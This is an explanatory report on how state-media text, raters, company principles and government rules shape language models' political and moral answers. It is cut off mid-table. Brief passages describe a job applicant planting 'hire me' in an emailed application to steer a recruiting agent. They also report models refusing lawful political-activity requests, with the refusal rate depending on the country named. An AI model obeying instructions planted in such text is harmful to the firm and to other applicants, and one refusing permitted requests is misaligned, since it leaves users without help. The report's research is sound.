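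About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, matched. Documents about football and the weather matched at around the same rate, but among documents that named political leaders and institutions, the rate ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, depending on the name.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. Most were other web pages that repeated official wording somewhere in their text, so a developer who excluded all official sites would still keep most of the matching documents. In Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026), Brandon Stewart, one of the researchers, describes the same phrasing moving through newspapers, apps and reposts "until it looks like part of the broader information environment".

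The university's summary also repeats the study's most striking comparison, that state text is 41 times as common as Chinese Wikipedia. The comparison is a little uneven because it counts state text wherever it appears but Wikipedia text only on Wikipedia's own site. When Waight and colleagues searched for copied Wikipedia text the same way they had searched for state text, the ratio was about 12.

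Commercial developers don't publish their training data, so the researchers in the second study tested whether five GPT and Claude models had memorised phrases typical of state-coordinated media. They gave each model the first ten words of each of 1,000 such phrases, and counted a phrase as memorised if the model's continuation was nearly the same as the original. The models had memorised between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as high a share as for common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. This makes it very probable that the models were trained on such text, but it doesn't show that the training changed their political answers.

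The main causal evidence comes from the third study, in which the researchers changed the training text. They took Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta trained on very little Chinese, and continued its pretraining on one of three sets of Chinese documents: scripted news, unscripted news from state-controlled media on similar topics and dates, or general web pages. They then gave each version the same post-training in English. GPT-4o compared each version's answers to 144 questions about China with those of a model that had received only the post-training.

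After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer than the original to questions in Chinese almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. When the researchers asked the original model in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, it answered that it was. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model called China a democratic country, but after training on the same number of general web pages, it still called China an autocratic state.

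All three sets made the answers more favourable overall, so part of the effect comes from Chinese text in general. But scripted news had the strongest effect, even compared with other state-controlled news about similar events. The effect also carried over to other languages, especially those that share characters with simplified Chinese, such as traditional Chinese and Japanese.

The size of the effect in this experiment is a poor guide to its size in commercial models. The researchers' own article, *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* (Good Authority, 2026), warns that recently added documents influence a model more. The scripted articles were also nearly the only Chinese text this model was trained on, whereas a commercial model would be trained on them alongside much other Chinese text. The experiment shows that scripted text can shift a model's answers, but not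 how far it has shifted those of GPT or Claude.

### The same question in two languages

Waight and colleagues tested commercial models for this effect by asking them the same political questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5's answers, all translated into one language. On questions about China, they judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable 75.3% of the time. On other questions they did so 52.8% of the time, which is close to chance. When a language model judged answers to a similar set of questions, the figure for China was 68.8% for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus, so larger models showed more of the effect.

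The fifth study found the same tendency with questions that real people had typed into ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites. About half of the political requests in the Chinese ChatGPT records were for school essays and work documents rather than for information or opinions. Such writing tasks are closer to what agents do. An agent that drafts a report in Chinese could put official phrasing into a document under its user's name.

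Because the researchers controlled the language, these comparisons show that asking in Chinese changes the answer, but they don't show that state text is the reason. People writing in Chinese might be warmer about China, or post-training might have taught the models to suit the likely reader. Several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but showed no clear preference on Britain and the United States. This counts somewhat against the first explanation because it resembles Beijing's foreign policy more than affection for one's own country, although uncensored Chinese opinion might lean the same way.

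Language does not account for everything, either. In one comparison, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was more favourable to China than GPT-4o on 99% of the prompts, in both languages. DeepSeek may have trained the model on more Chinese text, but post-training and the company's legal duties in China are equally plausible causes.

In the sixth study, the researchers asked four models about the leaders and institutions of 37 countries, in each country's national language and in English. Each country was chosen because it is home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language. The less press freedom a country had, the more often the models answered more favourably in its language than in English. The pattern mostly held when the researchers used Spanish or Chinese instead of English for the comparison, and it did not appear when the questions were about the United States or China instead.

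This last result is a correlation across countries, and countries with little press freedom also tend to be poorer and have less text online. Waight and colleagues accept that no single study is decisive, but argue that state control of the media best explains all six together. Their argument is convincing for China because they traced the text itself, but the evidence is much thinner for Turkmenistan or Vietnam, where they have only the correlation and an analogy with China.

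The models in the paper are old, so the team repeated three of the studies on newer ones. Good Authority reports the same relationship with press freedom for GPT-5.5 across 38 countries. *Memorization Evidence*, a page on the project's website, reports that newer and larger models, among a set that includes Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, have memorised more of the state phrases. Some of that increase may come from changes in the method. The researchers told the newer models to continue the text without comment, let them write up to 256 tokens instead of 64, and began accepting a match anywhere in the reply. The team did not repeat the added-pretraining experiment on a current model, so the causal evidence still comes from older Llama models.

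### State media in other languages

*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) measured state media across 114 languages by extracting every page from known state outlets in FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two open training sets. The resulting dataset has 118 million articles, but only about 58 million are distinct because FineWeb removes repeats within each crawl but not between crawls. The researchers kept the repeats because a model trained on these sets would be trained on them too. China is an unusual case because there is so much Chinese text besides state media.

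"State media" here includes both public broadcasters with editorial independence, such as the BBC, and outlets whose content a government controls, such as Russia's RT.

| Language | Pages from state media | Share of those from controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% |
| Hausa | 7.0% | 2.7% |
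| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Māori | 6.8% | 0% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |

The share is 1.0% for Russian and 0.2% for Chinese. The Chinese share is lower than the 1.64% of Chinese documents that matched state text in CulturaX, but that figure includes copies on other sites, while Li and colleagues count only pages on the outlets' own sites. Their shares therefore probably underestimate how much state-written text a model sees.

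A language can also have a high share of state-media pages without a single government dominating it. Li and colleagues class all of Belarus's state outlets as controlled, so the 40% of Belarusian-language state-media pages from other kinds of outlet must come from abroad.

Among English state-media pages, the share from controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. This rise affects little of the English text, because state media, controlled and independent together, make up only 0.2% to 0.6% of the pages. The figures use labels from 2025, when the agency that runs Voice of America moved from the independent category to the controlled one. With labels from 2022, the share rises from 33% to 82%.

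The latest jump has a more troubling likely cause, the loss of pages from independent outlets. Their number fell several-fold from late 2024, which Li and colleagues attribute to publishers blocking crawlers, while the number from controlled outlets changed far less. A government that wants its message to spread has no reason to block crawlers, unlike a broadcaster that wants to be paid for its work.

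Agents can also pick up such text after training, when they search the web. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4o and three other older models state-media articles and asked them which country various disputed territories belong to. The answers moved towards the claims of the country whose media the models read, most strongly when the articles were in English and aimed at foreigners. When the models were given articles from all the claimants, their answers were more consistent between languages but agreed less with Wikipedia, the study's measure of accuracy. Carefully filtering the training set would therefore not be enough to protect the recruiting agent if it looked up the status of Taiwan.

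### When a language has little text

A model trained on little text in a language might also give an inaccurate picture of what that language's speakers believe. Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues (2024) tested this on 21 country-language pairs in *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models*. They asked GPT-4o and the older GPT-4-turbo 94 World Values Survey questions in each language and told the models to answer as a citizen of the country. They counted an error whenever an answer differed from the national average by at least half of that average.

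The share of websites in each language accounted for 44% of the variation in GPT-4o's error rates across languages and 72% in GPT-4-turbo's. GPT-4o's error rate was more than five times as high for the languages with the least text as for those with the most. Kazemi and colleagues take the weaker link in GPT-4o as a sign that OpenAI had worked on other languages beyond collecting web text. But they also found that GPT-4o made more errors than GPT-4-turbo in languages with plenty of text, especially American English, which would also weaken the link.

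The definition of an error may exaggerate the relationship. If a country's average is 2 on a ten-point scale, an answer that is off by 1 counts as an error, but if the average is 8, the answer has to be off by 4. Averages are near the bottom of the scale in countries where most people consider something never justifiable, as many people in religious countries do about homosexuality. Some of those countries also have languages with little text online, so they could have more errors even if the model's answers were equally far off everywhere.

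Newer evidence fits the theory less well. In Sukiennik and colleagues' comparison, models reproduced little that was distinctive about China, even though Chinese text is not scarce. The amount of text probably matters, but so do its content and what developers do with it afterwards.

Waight and colleagues expect an institution to influence models most when it publishes a lot of consistently worded text in a language that has little other text and is mostly confined to one country. As a check outside politics, they examined models' answers about childhood and other vaccine schedules in over 59 countries. They concluded that public health agencies can influence models in a similar way, so the mechanism can spread useful advice as well as propaganda.

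### What an early model did with foreign texts

Almost every model that people use today has gone through extensive post-training, which makes it hard to see what the training text alone contributed. Johnson and colleagues had access to OpenAI's GPT-3 between June and October 2021, when it had received little post-training. English made up 93% of its training data, which included about 181 billion English words and 190 million Chinese words. The researchers had it summarise laws, speeches and philosophical works that express values less common in the United States.

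One text was the opening of an Australian firearms law, which calls gun possession a privilege conditional on public safety. Four of six summaries kept this idea reasonably well. Another blamed the Greens, an Australian party, and the last warned of confiscation and "the end of the right to self-defense" and urged Australians to ask their representatives to vote against the bill. Six of nine outputs distorted a passage in which Simone de Beauvoir criticises men's fantasies of conquest, and one turned it into dating advice about women preferring dangerous men. Of 20 summaries of a speech by Angela Merkel on Germany's duty to refugees, 6 were faithful and 10 changed the speech's values, for instance by arguing for limits on immigration.

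The gun summary illustrates how this can happen. A model with little post-training mostly continues documents, and a good deal of English text about new gun laws is presumably American campaign messages. The model's summaries of UN and UNESCO declarations kept more of the original values. Johnson and colleagues suggest this is because many countries had to agree on the declarations' wording.

These examples are only suggestive evidence of a specifically American tilt. The team chose texts that it expected to cause trouble, judged the summaries itself, and describes the examples as illustrative. It did not test American texts for comparison, so some of the distortions could be the mistakes of a weak summariser. The study does make it less likely that post-training explains all of the American slant in later models, since some of it seems to have been there before.

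### Whether any training text is neutral

English text may also carry national assumptions. A blogger at flyingpenguin objects that the *Nature* paper's criteria for Chinese propaganda apply equally to American narratives in English sources, using George Washington as an example. Li and colleagues also found 15.7 million English pages from US state media outlets, more than from any other country's.

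The objection is right that the comparisons measure only a difference. If a model is more favourable to China in Chinese than in English, the gap can't show which answer is fairer. Using Spanish as the baseline helps to rule out a peculiarity of English as the cause, but Spanish text isn't neutral either. Johnson and colleagues compare bias to the vantage point of a photograph, which people can identify and take into account but never remove.

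Some bodies of text are better to train on than others. English text about the US government contains a great deal of both praise and hostility, so a model trained on it has at least been exposed to both. Where censors delete criticism, the text lacks arguments that people in the country hold, and more training on that text won't supply them. Developers can't obtain a neutral mixture, but they can check whether their text includes the main positions in a dispute.

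This also complicates the obvious remedy for the dominance of English, which is to add more text in other languages. Nearly a fifth of the Uyghur web pages a developer would add are state media.

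## How human raters and company principles shape a model's judgments

A model could answer a question about divorce like a priest, a lawyer or an angry stranger on a forum, and post-training makes some of these answers far more likely than others. For this, a developer has to decide what counts as a good answer, who will judge answers by that standard, how to turn their judgments into a score, and how hard to train the model towards a high score. Each decision affects how much weight different people's values get. Even the seemingly technical decisions about scoring and training can make a disagreement between two countries almost disappear.

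### How verdicts become behaviour

The most common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Raters see two answers to the same request and choose the better one. The developer then trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict their choices. It gives each answer a score $r$, and the developer adjusts the scores until they fit the raters' choices under this formula:

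$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(r_A - r_B))}$$

The predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A depends only on the gap between the two scores. It is 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if A is one point ahead, and 88% if A is two points ahead. In the last step, the developer trains the original model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving away from its starting behaviour. Without the penalty, the model tends to drift towards odd answers that the reward model overrates.

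Suppose the raters compare two assessments of the job applicant who spent two years nursing a parent. A treats the gap as a weakness, and B treats it as a sign of good character. Country X supplies 80% of the raters, and 80% of them prefer A. Country Y supplies the other 20%, and 30% of them prefer A. Across the whole pool, 70% of raters prefer A (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70). Under the formula, that corresponds to a score gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

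The penalty is a coefficient $\beta$ multiplied by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved. If training reaches the best possible trade-off between score and penalty, the ratio of A to B in the model's output is

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)} \times \exp\left(\frac{r_A - r_B}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\pi_0$ stands for the probabilities before this training and $\pi$ for those after it. With equal starting odds and a weak penalty of $\beta = 0.1$, the ratio is exp(8.47), or about 4,800. So 70% of Y's raters preferred B, but the model gives B about once in 4,800 answers.

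Nobody has to have anything against country Y for this to happen. With $\beta = 1$, the model would produce A 70% of the time, exactly as often as the raters preferred it. With $\beta = 0.1$, training raises the odds of 7 to 3 to the tenth power. Hiring more raters from Y helps, but less than one might expect:

| Share of raters from Y | Pooled preference for A | Score gap | Output of the trained model |
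|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 1.39 | A about a million times as often as B |
| 20% | 70% | 0.85 | A about 4,800 times as often as B |
| 50% | 55% | 0.20 | A about 7 times as often as B |
| 60% | 50% | 0 | A and B equally often |
| 100% | 30% | −0.85 | B about 4,800 times as often as A |

Even with equal numbers of raters from each country, the model produces X's favourite about 88% of the time. Once Y supplies more than 60% of the raters, its favourite starts to crowd out X's in the same way. A representative sample of raters doesn't produce a representative model, because training still turns a modest majority into a near-certainty.

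Commercial models are unlikely to behave exactly like this, because the example assumes that nothing in a request indicates which country it comes from. If people in Y write in their own language, the reward model can learn to score B higher for requests in that language, and the trained model can then give each country the answer its majority prefers. Developers may also stop training well before the optimum. The example therefore indicates the direction of the effect well, but not its size.

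The formula also treats disagreement as noise. A pooled preference of 70% for A could mean that nearly everyone leans slightly towards A, or that two groups firmly disagree, and the score gap would be 0.85 either way. Some developers use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model. It uses the same formula, so pooling the raters has the same effect.

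### Raters and the instructions they follow

Developers publish little about who rates their models. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) cites earlier research reporting that raters are often crowdworkers, technology workers and university students, and often come from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. That research describes the field in general and doesn't identify which countries the raters of GPT, Claude or Qwen live in.

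Where raters live also matters less if they are applying someone else's rules. A rater in Nairobi who carefully follows guidelines written in San Francisco is passing on the judgments of the people who wrote them. OpenAI said in its *Large Language Model Spec* (2024), the first draft of its public rules for model behaviour, that it intended to use the document as guidelines for researchers and data labellers.

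The more specific the guidelines are, the less a rater's own outlook affects the ratings. If the guidelines require raters to prefer whichever assessment relies only on the applicant's work experience, an American and a Kenyan rater should both reject the assessment that praises the applicant for nursing a parent, whatever they privately think of it. If the guidelines ask only for the "fairer" assessment, both raters have to use their own idea of fairness. Recruiting raters in more countries should therefore change a model's judgments most on questions that the developer's guidelines leave vague.

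The comparisons alone don't show which of these happened. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale point out that a choice between two answers doesn't record why the rater made it, how strong the preference was, or whether the rater was thinking of personal taste or the public good. Their example is InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. OpenAI asked its raters to consider whether answers were helpful, honest and harmless, then collapsed their feedback into a single score, which doesn't distinguish a moral conviction from a preference for shorter paragraphs.

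### What people ask for without guidelines

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) collected ratings from 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers, including samples that match the censuses of the United Kingdom and the United States, who talked with language models and rated the answers. The study encouraged them to discuss values and cultural controversies but gave them no guidelines defining a good answer. Each rating is linked to a profile of the person who gave it, so other researchers can see who disagrees with whom rather than only a pooled percentage.

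PRISM also asked participants to imagine that they were instructing an AI model and to describe, in two to five sentences, how it should always behave and what they didn't want to see. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed all 1,500 answers, which averaged 40 words. One researcher sorted them by hand into about 50 values, and a second independently sorted a tenth of them. Their agreement was 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the percentages from this analysis are approximate.

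Truthfulness was the most common request, made by 49% of respondents, and no other value reached 25%. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale conclude that different people want different things, but the low percentages are weak evidence for this. In 40 words people mention whatever is on their minds, and someone who asks for accuracy may also want politeness, as the researchers acknowledge.

The better evidence comes from requests that contradict each other. People disagreed about whether a model should seem human, with 131 in favour and 76 against. One wanted to feel they were talking to a real person, while others found the idea creepy. Guardrails, the limits on what a model will discuss or help with, had 106 supporters and 38 opponents, some of whom called them censorship. Even people who agreed on truthfulness meant different things by it. Some wanted the consensus of experts, some wanted every side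 of the argument so that they could decide for themselves, and some wanted facts that others might find offensive. Training a reward model on all their ratings would settle these disputes in favour of whichever view more raters held.

The values that separate countries in the World Values Survey hardly appear in the responses. Of the 1,500 respondents, one asked for respect for elders, two for loyalty, two for a collective outlook and five for religious devotion. People may still care how a model handles these matters. Someone asked how a chatbot should behave probably thinks of its tone and accuracy, and few would foresee that software might one day have to judge the two years someone spent nursing a parent. Asking people for general principles is therefore a poor way to find out what they would want an agent to do in a particular case.

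Compared with the reference group, respondents from Germanic Europe were 21 percentage points more likely to ask for caution and critical thinking, and those from the Nordic countries were 19 points more likely to ask for a model that adapts to the user. Latin Americans were 13 points less likely to ask for truthfulness. But men were also 12.5 points less likely than women to ask for warmth and friendliness, and people with graduate degrees were 11 points more likely to ask for truthfulness, so nationality doesn't stand out among these factors. The researchers had no hypotheses in advance and tested many combinations, so some of these differences are probably due to chance. They tentatively explain the preference for caution in Germanic Europe but say they are unsure how to interpret the other differences.

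PRISM's sample is also less global than the 75 countries counted by Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale suggest. They also write that the participants came from only one country in Africa, two in South America and one unidentified country in Asia. Presumably the larger figure refers to something like birthplace and the smaller ones to residence. All the participants answered in English and did paid online work. For most of the world, PRISM therefore records the views of only a few people, who are unusually connected.

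People's ratings may not match their stated wishes. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 of the PRISM conversations and found 12 responses that made factual claims, and 9 of those responses contained at least one error. In two cases, the user had picked the answer with the most errors. These numbers are tiny, but the problem is easy to understand because a rater who doesn't know the facts can only reward an answer that sounds right.

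### Written principles and who writes them

In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a model does some of the rating by comparing answers using written principles. Anthropic then trains on those ratings. As a result, where human raters are located matters less, and whoever writes the principles has more influence. The judging model's own assumptions also affect the ratings, because it has to interpret the principles to apply them.

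According to Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, an early version of Anthropic's principles, from 2023, drew on the UN's declaration of human rights and on the work of AI research labs. One principle was to choose the response least likely to seem "harmful or offensive to a non-western audience". This treats most of humanity as a single audience and requires the model to predict how that audience would react. Models did badly at this when Sukiennik and colleagues had them play average citizens of various countries.

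The current document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), is much longer. It describes the character that Anthropic wants Claude to have and gives reasons for most of it. Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith are the lead authors. The document also credits three other named people, "several Claude models", many unnamed contributors and, in the acknowledgements, external reviewers. It is written mainly for Claude to read.

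Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that Anthropic uses the constitution directly in training, to generate examples and rank answers. There is some outside evidence that training on such a text affects the model. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, reports that Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long description of its core values that was not in its system prompt. Askell then confirmed that Anthropic had used the description in training. But a model that can recite a text doesn't necessarily act on it, and Askell and colleagues warn that Claude's behaviour won't always match the constitution.

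OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), dozens of employees have written parts of it, anyone at the company can propose changes, and a group drawn from several departments approves the result. It is written mainly for people rather than for the model. OpenAI also takes comments from the public, partly through organised consultations, and has changed the text in response, but it makes the final decision itself. OpenAI revises the text often. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) list four revisions between September 2025 and August 2026, and a larger one followed on 29 October 2026.

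Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale cite the researcher Varshney, who objects that AI companies present their own values as universal and impose them on a worldwide audience. OpenAI in effect replies that its models follow instructions and don't pursue the good of humanity as a goal of their own. It writes that it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level" if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society.

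That reply works better for some people than for others. The Model Spec ranks instructions by their source, with OpenAI's fixed rules first, then its other system-level instructions, then those of the business that builds on the model, and then the user's. A German firm that dislikes a default can write a different instruction, but the Kenyan applicant can't, because text that reaches the model through a tool, such as an emailed application, has no authority by default. Askell and colleagues similarly distinguish the people Claude works for from other people whose interests it should consider. There are good reasons for this, since an applicant could otherwise write "hire me" and the agent might obey. But it means the applicant depends on the defaults and on the firm.

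### Rules and judgment on contested moral questions

Askell and colleagues generally prefer to have Claude use good judgment rather than follow fixed rules. They define good values as care for others and ethical motivation, combined with the practical wisdom to apply them, rather than as a list of correct values. They keep firm rules for cases where mistakes would be very serious or where people might exploit the lack of a rule. They prefer judgment partly because training on a narrow rule can have side effects. For example, they fear that if they trained Claude always to recommend professional help when someone discusses emotions, it might learn more broadly to protect itself at the person's expense.

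Asking a model to show good character leaves much undecided when cultures differ about what a good person would do. A model asked to judge the two-year gap wisely has to draw its idea of wisdom mostly from pretraining text, which has the English-language tilt described earlier. But judgment can at least take local circumstances into account, whereas a fixed rule would impose one answer on every country. Which approach serves the Kenyan applicant better depends on how much the model knows about Kenya and whether it uses that knowledge, neither of which a constitution can guarantee.

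OpenAI argues that intelligence alone cannot settle moral disagreements, so it publishes more of the answers for outsiders to criticise. Under its *Model Spec* (2025), a model asked whether euthanasia should be legal should generally describe the relevant laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a side. If asked whether genocide is justified or slavery should be legal, it should clearly answer that both are wrong. OpenAI says scientific objectivity and deliberative discourse influenced this approach, and concedes that neutrality on matters some people find morally offensive may be controversial.

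One of OpenAI's examples is about the jirga, a council of elders that settles disputes in parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan. The approved answer explains why communities value it and adds that some rulings have drawn criticism on human rights grounds. The rejected answer recommends replacing it with modern courts. This is a real attempt to stop a model from treating foreign institutions as defective versions of American ones. But OpenAI describes such traditions as "less mainstream," which is an outsider's view, since jirgas are presumably mainstream to the people who use them.

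The rule on balance has a similar gap. It tells the model to give each position attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it, but doesn't specify whose acceptance counts. Homosexuality has wide acceptance in some countries and very little in others, so a model following the rule could emphasize opposite positions depending on which population it used as the reference. It would most likely use whichever population dominates its training text.

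These defaults on moral questions are adjustable. In another of OpenAI's examples, a business instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the model does so. But neither businesses nor users can override the rule on fairness between individuals. The model must give the same proof of Pythagoras' theorem the same mark whether the student is called Mike or Maria, and it should not favour anyone because of demographic details unless the law or the context requires it. If the recruiting agent follows this rule, it won't mark an applicant down for having a Kenyan name. Treating names equally doesn't settle whether nursing a parent should count in someone's favour, because that depends on what merit is.

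OpenAI also limits how far local versions of its own consumer products can depart from the common rules. Adapting to a country may change style and other weak defaults, but nothing ranked higher unless the law requires it. A country's laws can therefore change ChatGPT's behaviour there in ways that its moral customs cannot.

The October 2026 revision reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) judges the old and new texts similar in philosophy and practice, with the ranking of instructions essentially unchanged. He still sees the Spec as a set of rules for action, and thinks the contrast with Anthropic's emphasis on character has, if anything, grown. He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, and so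 don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. This is a serious weakness when countries disagree about morality, because most of the cases that matter there are hard.

The revision also changed OpenAI's fixed rule that an agent should control the side effects of its actions and tell people about them. Mowshowitz notes that this rule is now a default that users can explicitly override. A firm in a hurry could therefore tell its recruiting agent to convert foreign grades and reject applicants without checking, although an agent might have done much the same under the old rule.

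*OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the value of care includes following relevant social and professional norms, and that OpenAI has added a default that models do so. This gives a model a reason to depart from its usual assumptions when it works somewhere with different customs. For the recruiting agent, the relevant norms could be those of the German firm or those of the Kenyan applicants, and where they conflict the model has to favour one.

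## How government rules shape what models will say

Companies write their principles within the limits of the law, and some governments have rules about what a model may say. These rules can require a developer to alter a model's weights before offering a service or winning a contract. The developer chooses the technical means of complying, which determines how widely the effect spreads. Some measures run only on the developer's own servers, while changes to the weights are present in any copy that people download.

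### From legal duty to model behaviour

If a law forbids content that undermines national unity, a regulator may want to know what a model will write about the status of Taiwan. The regulator can require the developer to ask the model a long list of questions before release and show that enough of the answers are acceptable, since nobody can tell what the model will write by inspecting its weights.

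To meet government rules on what a model may say, a developer can remove pages that dispute the official position from the pretraining text, so the model learns fewer arguments against that position. The developer can also tell raters to give low scores to answers that dispute it, which trains the model to refuse the question or give the official answer. On its own website, the developer can add instructions to the system prompt or run a separate filter that checks users' questions and the model's answers.

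Filtering the training text and training the model both change the weights, so their effects remain in every copy of the model. The system prompt and the separate filter are part of the hosted service, so a firm that downloads the model doesn't get them. Several Chinese chatbots block content at the input, at the output and during web searches. Some send nearly complete answers to the user's device without displaying them, so the model must have written those answers before the filter blocked them.

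An older test, ChinaTalk's *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots*, found that the Chinese models Qianwen and Baichuan answered differently on Hugging Face than on their platforms for Chinese users. DeepSeek followed the party line in both places. A refusal on a company's website is therefore poor evidence of how a downloaded copy will behave.

### China's rules

Since 15 August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China have had to follow the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. Article 4 requires services to uphold the core socialist values, an official list of twelve that includes patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. It prohibits content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. It also requires steps to prevent discrimination on grounds including ethnicity, faith,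 nationality, sex, age, profession and health, at every stage from choosing training data to running the service.

Other articles require developers to give raters clear labelling rules that conform to the Measures, train the raters and spot-check their work. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop it, correct the model through further training, and report it. Services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities.

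A technical standard sets numerical requirements for these duties. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), describes the current version, GB/T 45654-2025. Developers must exclude any source of training data in which more than 5% of the content is "illegal or undesirable information". They must check at least 4,000 items from each body of text by hand, and 96% of them must pass. They also need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, from which they draw 1,000 at random to test the model.

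The standard's predecessor, SAC/TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), listed the same number of risks, including eight violations of core socialist values and nine kinds of discrimination. At least 90% of a model's answers in the random test had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of one set of questions and no more than 5% of another, each containing at least 500 questions. The second set included questions about China's political system, history and culture, so a model that refused everything to do with China would have failed. The safest way to pass was to train the model to answer many political questions in an approved way, which is much harder for users to notice than a refusal.

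On 8 May 2026, three Chinese government bodies issued a policy on AI agents, translated in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*. Under the policy, agents' behaviour should conform to "mainstream societal values", and developers should work on built-in rules and guardrails to keep agents within the law. Users should keep the final say over what an agent does on its own. Sensitive sectors face filing, testing and product recalls, while office work relies largely on self-assessment. The policy sets directions for later rules and standards but no pass marks yet. Separate draft rules for human-like AI were more explicit about culture. They would have required training data aligned with "socialist core values and traditional Chinese culture", according to Rahmat Lim's *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI*.

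### American and European rules

The United States has no general law on what models may say about politics, but the federal government sets conditions on the models it buys. An order of 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, sets two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, bars it from slanting its answers towards "ideological dogmas", and the order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example. Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

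A vendor can meet part of this by disclosing information such as its system prompt or test results to the agency. In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how agencies spend money, issued guidance requiring agencies to obtain documents such as the vendor's acceptable-use policy and a description of the model. Users must also have a way to report bad answers. The guidance gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. A vendor that breaks the terms can lose the contract and have to pay for removing the model. The guidance has no equivalent of China's bank of test questions.

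This makes the order's effect on the weights hard to predict. If a company retrained the one model it sells to everybody, a purchasing rule for American agencies would also affect a user in Nairobi. The company could instead write a separate system prompt for government customers and change nothing else. Pressure on values can also come from outside government. *Position* (2026), a paper on how alignment methods could help censors, warns that companies can use the same methods to promote their own ideology.

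The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act does not prescribe political positions. Its strictest duties depend on what a system is used for, and it classes filtering job applications and evaluating candidates as high-risk. Developers of such systems must examine their data for biases that could harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and design the systems so that a person can oversee them. Employers must tell applicants that they are using the system and assign a competent person to oversee it. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

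Government rules can influence a model's moral judgments without mentioning them. An agent that marks applicants down for career gaps spent nursing a parent would probably reject more women than men, because women do more unpaid care. A bias check could flag this as possible sex discrimination, and the developer might then train the agent to ignore such gaps. That would remove the penalty, but it would also stop the agent from treating the caregiving as a sign of good character.

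| Rules | Who must comply | What they require | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's Interim Measures | Providers of generative AI services to the public in mainland China | Core socialist values, no prohibited political content, steps against discrimination | Security assessment and filing for services that can influence opinion |
| US order of July 2025 | Vendors selling language models to federal agencies | Truth-seeking and ideological neutrality | Vendors' documents and contract terms |
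| EU rules on high-risk systems | Developers and users of systems for listed purposes, including hiring | Bias checks and human oversight, with no prescribed opinions | Technical documentation and conformity assessment |

Of the three, only the EU rules would apply to the German firm's recruiting agent. The firm isn't a US agency, and the Interim Measures exclude uses that don't serve the public in mainland China. The EU rules don't address Taiwan, but if the agent runs on a downloaded Chinese model, China's rules could still influence how it records a degree from Taipei.

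### Refusals that depend on the country named

In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity to test whether political restrictions show up in models' behaviour. The requests covered 18 topics, with 12 versions of each. Each version asked for help either stating an opinion or organising other people, either supported or opposed the government, and was set in China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. Only the city names and the word for the government changed between settings.

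The Chinese models were Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6, and the American ones were GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. A third group contained two small open-weight models, one from each country. All received the requests in English. The figures are the percentages of requests the models refused outright.

| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented place | Organising people | Stating an opinion |
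|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese | 86.1 | 24.0 | 28.5 | 59.7 | 32.6 |
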